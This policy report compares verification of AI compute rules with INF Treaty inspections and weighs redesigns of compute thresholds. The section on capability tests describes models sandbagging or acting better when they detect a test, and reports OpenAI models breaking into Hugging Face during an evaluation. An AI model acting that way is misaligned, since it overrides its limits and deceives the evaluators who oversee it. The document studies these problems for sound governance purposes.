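A location check is fairly simple. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the check shows only where a chip is, and a chip in the right building can still be used in a forbidden run.

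Counting operations inside the chip would answer the question directly. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who controlled the chip's basic software could tamper with them. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a version that a rival government could trust, and it would then take about four more years to spread through the world's data centres. If the companies began today, it would be in widespread use sometime between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. That is a much longer wait than the 21 months it took the inspectors at Votkinsk to get their X-ray machine, which they already considered long.

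Inspectors could rerun part of a training run only if the developer saved copies of the model at intervals and recorded the data used between them. They would then pick an interval, repeat that part of the training on computers that both sides trust, and compare the result with the next saved copy. A developer that had invented the record would not know in advance which interval the inspectors would choose. The method would not reveal a second run that the developer never declared, and nobody has yet shown that it is both efficient and secure.

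Power readings could help with undeclared runs, because every operation uses energy. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes from measurements on real chips that power readings limit hidden computation only weakly on their own, but much better when combined with strict checks on the declared work.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The device would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint that exposes any later change to the data but cannot be used to reconstruct them. An auditor could afterwards demand the original data for any fingerprint and have a secure facility check them. Inspectors would monitor what crosses the perimeter without entering the data centre, much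 as they did at the Votkinsk missile plant. A secret training run would be of little use if its owner could not get the finished model out. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but it would fall far short of a device proven against a hostile government.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation by itself. The three nearest to ready are also the oldest methods: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. The other three rely on chip features, network taps or physical sensors, and cheats could probably get around them until research has advanced a good deal. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, but how well it works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, which nobody can measure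 in advance.

How much of this a government needs depends on whom it is checking. California and the European Commission deal with companies, which keep accounts, rent chips, can be taken to court and employ people who change jobs. Records and visits would give these regulators much of what they need, and present laws lack an independent check more by choice than because of technical limits. A treaty between rival states has to work even if a government falsifies its records, guards its buildings and imprisons whistleblowers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even then, protection against tampering need not be perfect, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. Nuclear inspectors apply roughly the same standard.

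These methods may also become harder to use over time, because governments can insist on new security features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. China is spending heavily to end its reliance on those companies, and it could succeed before chips with the new features are in place.

### The price of being inspected

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors. Daley (2026) uses the episode in *Proving the Negative* to argue that no instrument can determine how much checking is enough. Governments decide how much doubt to accept, and domestic opponents of an agreement can always present the remaining doubt as proof that the agreement is worthless.

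Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. To check a declaration, inspectors would want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This information would also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory runs its most valuable process. Fear of revealing this leads each government to restrict access, which makes the other side more doubtful. The other side then asks for more access, and the fear grows. Daley thinks AI makes this worse because better software can extract more secrets from the same harmless-looking records, including records collected years before.

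Daley proposes "filterability" as the remedy. The inspected side should be able to verify that a monitoring system reveals whether that side complied and as little else as possible. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether anyone can build such a system for data centres.

INF inspectors could largely check compliance without learning much else about the missiles. With a neutron detector, they could tell whether a canister held one warhead or three, but they learned little about how the warheads worked. The guards at the gates never saw the production line. CargoScan was more sensitive because it made pictures of one of the Soviet Union's newest missiles, and the storage of the tapes was among the Soviet concerns in the 1990 dispute. The two governments settled that dispute within a month because the question was narrow and an inspector needed only one length and one diameter. Nobody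 has yet found a measurement of a data centre that answers the legal question so completely and reveals so little else.

### How long cheating could last and what it would gain

A hidden missile has to stay hidden for as long as it is useful. It needs a launcher, a trained crew, maintenance and somewhere to be kept, and each of these gives the other side another way to find it. If American inspectors had chosen their 20 short-notice visits a year at random from the 133 declared Soviet sites, they would have had a 39 per cent chance of visiting any particular site within three years. A secret stock at an undeclared site would have escaped those visits, but satellites or informers could still have exposed it at any time.

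Hiding a few dozen SS-20s would have gained the Soviet Union little, because thousands of its strategic warheads could already reach the same cities. A new type of missile would have been more useful, but it needed flight tests, which other countries can observe. Slow detection was therefore tolerable. American officials took about six years after the first suspicious tests of the 9M729 to accuse Russia publicly, and the military balance in Europe hardly changed in that time.

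A training run ends much sooner. With the same 20 visits a year among 133 sites, inspectors would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of arriving at a particular data centre during a 29-day run. They might still discover the run later from its records, its electricity use or an employee. But as Daley notes, that would be too late for a warning, because the owner would already have the model and could have copied it.

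Inspectors also could not confirm the destruction of an AI model as they confirmed the destruction of missiles under the treaty. At Kapustin Yar, a Soviet test site, they watched the last SS-20 being destroyed and knew that it was gone. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. An inspector could watch a developer delete it without knowing whether there was a copy on another disk.

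A country that cheats gains a temporary lead, and estimates of algorithmic progress give a rough idea of how long it would last. Suppose every country agrees to stay below 10^26 operations and one secretly uses 10^27. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the others will need about 2.1 years to match that model without breaking the rule. If they become 6 times as efficient each year, it will take about 1.3 years. An inspection system that took six years to establish a violation, as happened with the 9M729, would do so long after the advantage had run out.

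Whether a lead of one or two years is worth the risk depends on what a government thinks it can do with it. Daley expects monitoring to appeal to rivals who both believe that any lead will be temporary, since each then gains more from early warning than from surprise. A government that expects a lead to become permanent has a strong reason to cheat and very little to fear from an inspector who arrives afterwards. To deter that government, inspectors would have to detect a forbidden run within days or weeks, while it was still going on. That requires continuous monitoring inside the data centre, and the methods for it will not be ready until the 2030s.

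## Ways to redesign a compute rule so that less escapes it

Perfect inspection would not stop a developer from building a dangerous model below the threshold, because the rule allows it. Companies, researchers and legislators have therefore proposed changes to the rule. Some would lower the threshold or let officials change it quickly. Others would regulate by other measures, such as the size of the developer, a model's test results, or the share of its chips that a company uses for research.

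### A lower line for large developers

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a federal law for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it.

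Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations offsets only one or two years of algorithmic progress. Even if algorithms improve only threefold a year, developers can already reach the capability lawmakers had in mind in October 2023 with less than 10^25 operations.

The best-known opponent is David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Sacks responded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what leading models take. He argued that smaller developers would bear the costs and that rich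 laboratories could absorb them more easily, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports.

Under the framework, a start-up with little revenue and a modest budget would have no duties even if it trained a model with 10^26 operations. Sacks has a stronger case about the long run. A company that earns $500 million a year from AI can easily afford a run of 10^25 operations, which cost about $7 million in chip time in 2024. Among companies of that size, the compute threshold would soon exempt only those that train no large models. Anthropic would adjust the revenue threshold for inflation but not for the industry's growth, and a company that doubles its AI revenue every year goes from $50 million to $500 million in a little over three years.

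His comparison with leading models, which he puts at roughly 10^27 operations, is less convincing. The largest models may well take that many, but a threshold near that figure would miss the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Critics who want stricter rules have focused on what the government could do once a model is above the compute threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the model would also have to pose an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

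Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the harm figures came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. He thinks officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court later. California uses the same figures to define the risks that companies must assess, but the draft would use them to decide whether the government may act at all, so a high figure does more harm in the draft.

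### A ban with a monitored tier beneath it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, want a much lower threshold and a much harsher consequence for crossing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and supervision to train between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and training below 10^22 would be unrestricted.

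This is the closest AI counterpart to the INF Treaty's double zero, which banned a second class of missiles because they could replace the first. The comparison is an inference, and it is only partial because the draft supervises its lower band instead of banning it.

The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. An inspector who found such a group anywhere else would have proof of a violation without knowing what the chips had computed, just as an American inspector who found an SS-20 outside a declared site would have had proof of one.

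An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. The owner of one small cluster could therefore secretly train a model that needed approval, but could hardly train a banned one. Reaching 10^24 in three months would take 20 such clusters working together.

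*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a fuller text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast enough connection or work together over a network. It also settles questions that existing laws leave open. It defines training to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any search that changes a model's parameters. It would require developers to count their operations both as performed and as the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, then report the higher figure, so that changing the number format cannot reduce the total.

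A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to training after the main run and to all further training of models that existed before the treaty. For an open model with 70 billion parameters, that allows about 240 billion tokens of extra training, and the developer would have to report anything beyond 24 billion. This would close the gap for large-scale adaptation, but not for a modification that costs a few hundred dollars.

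A developer in the supervised band would submit its training code and an estimate of the total compute, and give inspectors access to its data. If the treaty's agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could begin training, though the agency could extend that period. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

These limits would be very restrictive. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about six times as much. At 2024 prices, a run of 10^24 operations cost about $700,000 and one of 10^22 about $7,000, so many university groups would need an international agency's permission for their work. People could keep using existing models, and the agency's council could vote by a two-thirds majority to allow exceptions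 for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers train dangerous models below 10^24. Inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that supervised runs used only approved methods. A new algorithm in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The INF Treaty could leave research unrestricted because no laboratory discovery could extend the range of the tactical missiles an army already had.

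Anyone who thinks China would cheat will object to the whole plan, as Dodge and Hochberg object to AI arms control in general. Scher and colleagues answer that the plan would rely on inspection rather than trust, but they concede that governments do not yet have the will for such an agreement. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They believe the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they expect new methods to weaken it.

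### A line that officials can move

If algorithms keep improving, a compute rule needs a way to change its threshold without a new law or treaty. *A Tentative Draft* would let the head of the agency's technical staff change the thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. If the members could not agree within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes would be enough to change the rule for every country in the treaty.

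That is a lot of power for a small group, and no large government is likely to grant it easily. A developer could start a three-month training run legally and find in the second month that it had become illegal. Anthropic has proposed criteria that it wants an American agency to review at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion. This process would be slower but more predictable.

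Officials also need a method for choosing the new number. An early version of California's SB 1047 tried to make the threshold adjust automatically. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, the bill would have covered a model below 10^26 operations if its developer expected it to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. But no model in use in 2024 had reached 10^26, as Hooker noted at the time, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that did not exist.

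Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest a more practical method. A panel of experts would track a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold whenever a developer matched an earlier score with less compute. Suppose the best model of one year took 10^25 operations, and a year later a model that took 3 × 10^24 matched its score. The panel would then lower the threshold to 30 per cent of its old value, less a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

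The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* also calls for a definition that changes, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its author, Michelle Lopes Maldonado, worries that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred, many of them harmless. To keep the group small, officials would have to raise the threshold, whereas the expert panel would lower it. A law that only requires regular reviews therefore leaves whoever conducts them to decide whether the threshold should go up or down.

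Lowering the threshold works only while inspectors can find the computers powerful enough to exceed it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose this ability. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI agreement, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Eventually, someone could train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster. Barnett writes that rules based on compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

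Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. The table gives rough estimates of how long it would be before someone could train it within a year on either 16 H100s, which is the draft agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters, or one consumer card with a peak speed of 2 × 10^14 operations per second. The estimates assume that both run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 16 H100s are enough | Until one consumer card is enough |
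|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 9.6 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

Some improvements help much less at small scale, which probably makes the window longer than calculated, but consumer cards will also get faster, which shortens it. At any of these rates, lowering the threshold postpones the problem by years, not decades, unless governments also slow research. Barnett thinks they would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

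Small clusters could also work together over the internet. To limit this, governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a capable opponent might hide the traffic. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of chips into hidden sites as difficult to reverse. Refusing international inspection, by contrast, is a political choice that a government can reverse. On this argument, governments should start by tracking chips, which costs little now and keeps a later ban possible.

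### Rules that follow the company

The three American state laws use company size to exempt developers. A rule could instead cover everything a large developer does, including the models it trains below the compute threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a law review article on the weaknesses of compute as a legal measure, lists revenue and number of users among the alternatives.

Anthropic's framework already partly does this. Once a developer meets the two conditions, it must cover in its risk reports every model it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. A large company that distilled its best model into a much smaller one would therefore have to report on both. New York's legislators tried to cover distilled models directly in the first version of the RAISE Act, but removed the clause in March 2026, when they adopted California's wording.

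The spending test also helps with a gap in the state laws, which impose few duties on a well-funded start-up with little revenue. But its $1 billion threshold is high. A run of 10^27 operations would have cost about $700 million in 2024, and perhaps $410 million now if the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 1.3 each year. A start-up that spent $900 million on research and development could pay for such a run and stay outside the framework if its revenue was below $500 million.

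A test based on company size would miss a small company that fine-tunes another developer's open model, or a criminal who downloads one. The INF Treaty had a similar gap, because it banned two countries from having certain missiles while China freely built the same kinds. A company could also avoid the test by splitting its research and sales into separate companies, unless the law counted affiliates together, as California's does.

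The main objection to a company test is that a developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. The Center for Data Innovation complains that compute thresholds can put models with identical capabilities under different rules, and a company test would do so more openly. But it might meet less resistance than a lower compute threshold, because Sacks objects mainly to the effect on small firms, and a rule for the ten largest developers would exempt them. Large developers are also most likely to build a dangerous capability first, so a company test suits new capabilities better than older ones that have become cheap to build.

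### Tests of what a model can do

A law could instead require safeguards, or a halt, when a model passes a capability evaluation for some dangerous ability. Such evaluations are the AI counterpart of a missile's test flight. The law would apply whether the ability came from a huge training run, a better algorithm, a stronger teacher model or a set of tools.

Companies have voluntarily used capability triggers for several years. Under an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would strengthen its security and its controls on use when a model reached specified capabilities in two fields, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the time of GPT-4, would have had all frontier developers pause certain work if a test revealed a sufficiently dangerous ability in one company's model.

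However, a test needs a model, and by the time the model exists it may be too late. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few, so a finished model is much harder to contain. The MIRI draft would allow testing at intervals during training, which reduces this delay. Developers can also forecast results, and in *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* one developer promises to estimate from smaller models how much compute would take a model past the developer's own capability limits. Such forecasts are reasonable for scores that rise smoothly but poor for abilities that appear suddenly.

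The developer also has to measure the most the model can do, as the treaty counted the full distance a cruise missile could fly. A short test with no tools and one attempt per question can understate a model's abilities, just as a flight that ends at 480 km with fuel left in the tank understates a missile's range. The same developer's framework therefore lets testers have the model reason step by step and combine many answers, and it sets the limits low because simple benchmarks only approximate dangerous skills. For an open model, a fair test would also include some fine-tuning, since users can do that too.

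Unlike a missile, a language model can pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial task or an unusual set of files, and may then behave differently from how it would with a customer. If it performs worse on purpose, its score will be too low. If it only behaves better, testers will measure its abilities correctly but underestimate how likely it is to misuse them. A law that halted every model above some score would also give developers a reason not to test thoroughly. The test itself can be dangerous. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a capability evaluation.

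Another reason Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger is that testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, while a compute limit also covers unforeseen ones. This advantage matters much less for a known danger, such as help with a pathogen, because experts can write a test for it.

Someone also has to do the testing, and both the developer and the government have interests in the result. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Anthropic's own June framework proposed a better approach, in which government agencies would license and rate evaluators and, in the most serious cases, assign them to developers at random. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July,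 sets standards for evaluators.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers a scheme that would regulate companies by the risk their models pose. The group thinks the scheme would be ideal if it worked well, because companies would have a reason to choose safer methods even if those methods were only a tenth as efficient. But risk assessment is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with this scheme than with a rule about compute.

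Sacks would avoid both. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. Europe's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December. Liability has no threshold, so a company can't escape it by keeping a model below one, and it requires no tests in advance. But courts apply it only after the harm, and a lawsuit against a company that has caused a catastrophe could recover only what the company owns.

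For most purposes, it is still sensible to use compute as a first filter and test results to decide what happens to the models above it. The legal research group LawAI recommended roughly this to California. Models below the filter would still go untested. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which could cover those models if somebody had a duty to test them. An early version of SB 1047 combined a compute filter with an assessment of capabilities, letting a developer claim an exemption after finding that its model could not cause massive harm, but legislators removed the exemption.

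### Limits on loss and on research computing

In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki put forward the idea of common limits based on pre-training loss. Such a limit could require a developer to stop a training run once the model predicted an agreed sample of text too well. Developers measure loss throughout training, so they could stop before the model was finished. A better algorithm would bring the model to the limit with fewer operations. This would close the largest gap in a fixed compute threshold, which is that better algorithms let developers train more capable models without crossing it.

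The limit could also fall gradually. If it fell only as fast as the loss of OpenAI's models did before 2026, their loss could fall at only about a seventh of its recent rate. But Kaplan's examples show that OpenAI's models became far more capable in those earlier years while their loss hardly changed, and this limit would have permitted all of those gains.

Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text, because a company that trained heavily on code would reach the limit sooner if the text was code than if it was novels. They would have to keep that text out of their training data and let outsiders check the result. This is possible, but a loss limit would need its own inspectorate.

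In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (18 November 2026), Larsen and Dean propose regulating how a company divides its computing. Each company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. A cap would limit the share used for research that makes models more capable. It would cover experiments, data generation, training and any use of the company's own models to assist in these. The company could use the rest for customers and safety research.

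In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its computing used for capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself, by about a year. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent disaster, and they want governments to use that time to prepare a more lasting measure, such as MIRI's agreement.

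This design addresses the source of the problem with compute thresholds because it covers the experiments developers run to find better algorithms, and most of those experiments use far fewer than 10^25 operations. A company could not escape the rule by splitting one large run into many small ones. It would also still earn money from its chips, whereas a ban on large runs might leave many of them idle.

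However, the cap applies to a share of a total that keeps growing. If the company in the example doubled its computing every year, 15 per cent of the new total would exceed the original 64 per cent after about 2.1 years. The company would also have 2.7 times as much computing as before for serving customers, and some of it could go into longer reasoning on dangerous requests. The categories are also hard to define, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety, so the cap would slow some safety research. They admit many cases are borderline and say they are not very confident in any detail.

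An agreement among American laboratories would not restrict companies outside it, including Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project recommends replacing a domestic scheme with an international one as early as possible.

### Which gap each design closes

The judgements in the table are inferences from how each design works. "Better algorithms" means developers need less compute each year for the same capability, and "longer reasoning" includes repeated attempts at a task.

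| Design | Better algorithms | Distillation and fine-tuning | Longer reasoning | Specialised models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower line, 10^25 | for one or two years | no | no | no | more companies to supervise |
| Ban above 10^24, supervision from 10^22 | partly, by restricting research | only above 10^22 | no | only above 10^22 | ends frontier training, needs worldwide inspection |
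| Line that officials can move | until small clusters are enough | no | partly, if officials allow for it | no | uncertainty, and power for a few officials |
| Company size or spending | within large companies | within large companies | within large companies | within large companies | misses small firms and users of open models |
| Capability evaluations | yes | yes, if someone tests the modified model | yes, if testers allow enough attempts | yes, if a test exists for the field | the model must exist first, and results can be too low |
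| Limit on pre-training loss | yes, in pre-training | no | no | no | needs a shared, secret sample of text |
| Cap on the share of compute for capabilities research | partly, by slowing experiments | within participating companies | no | within participating companies | audits, disputed categories and slower research |
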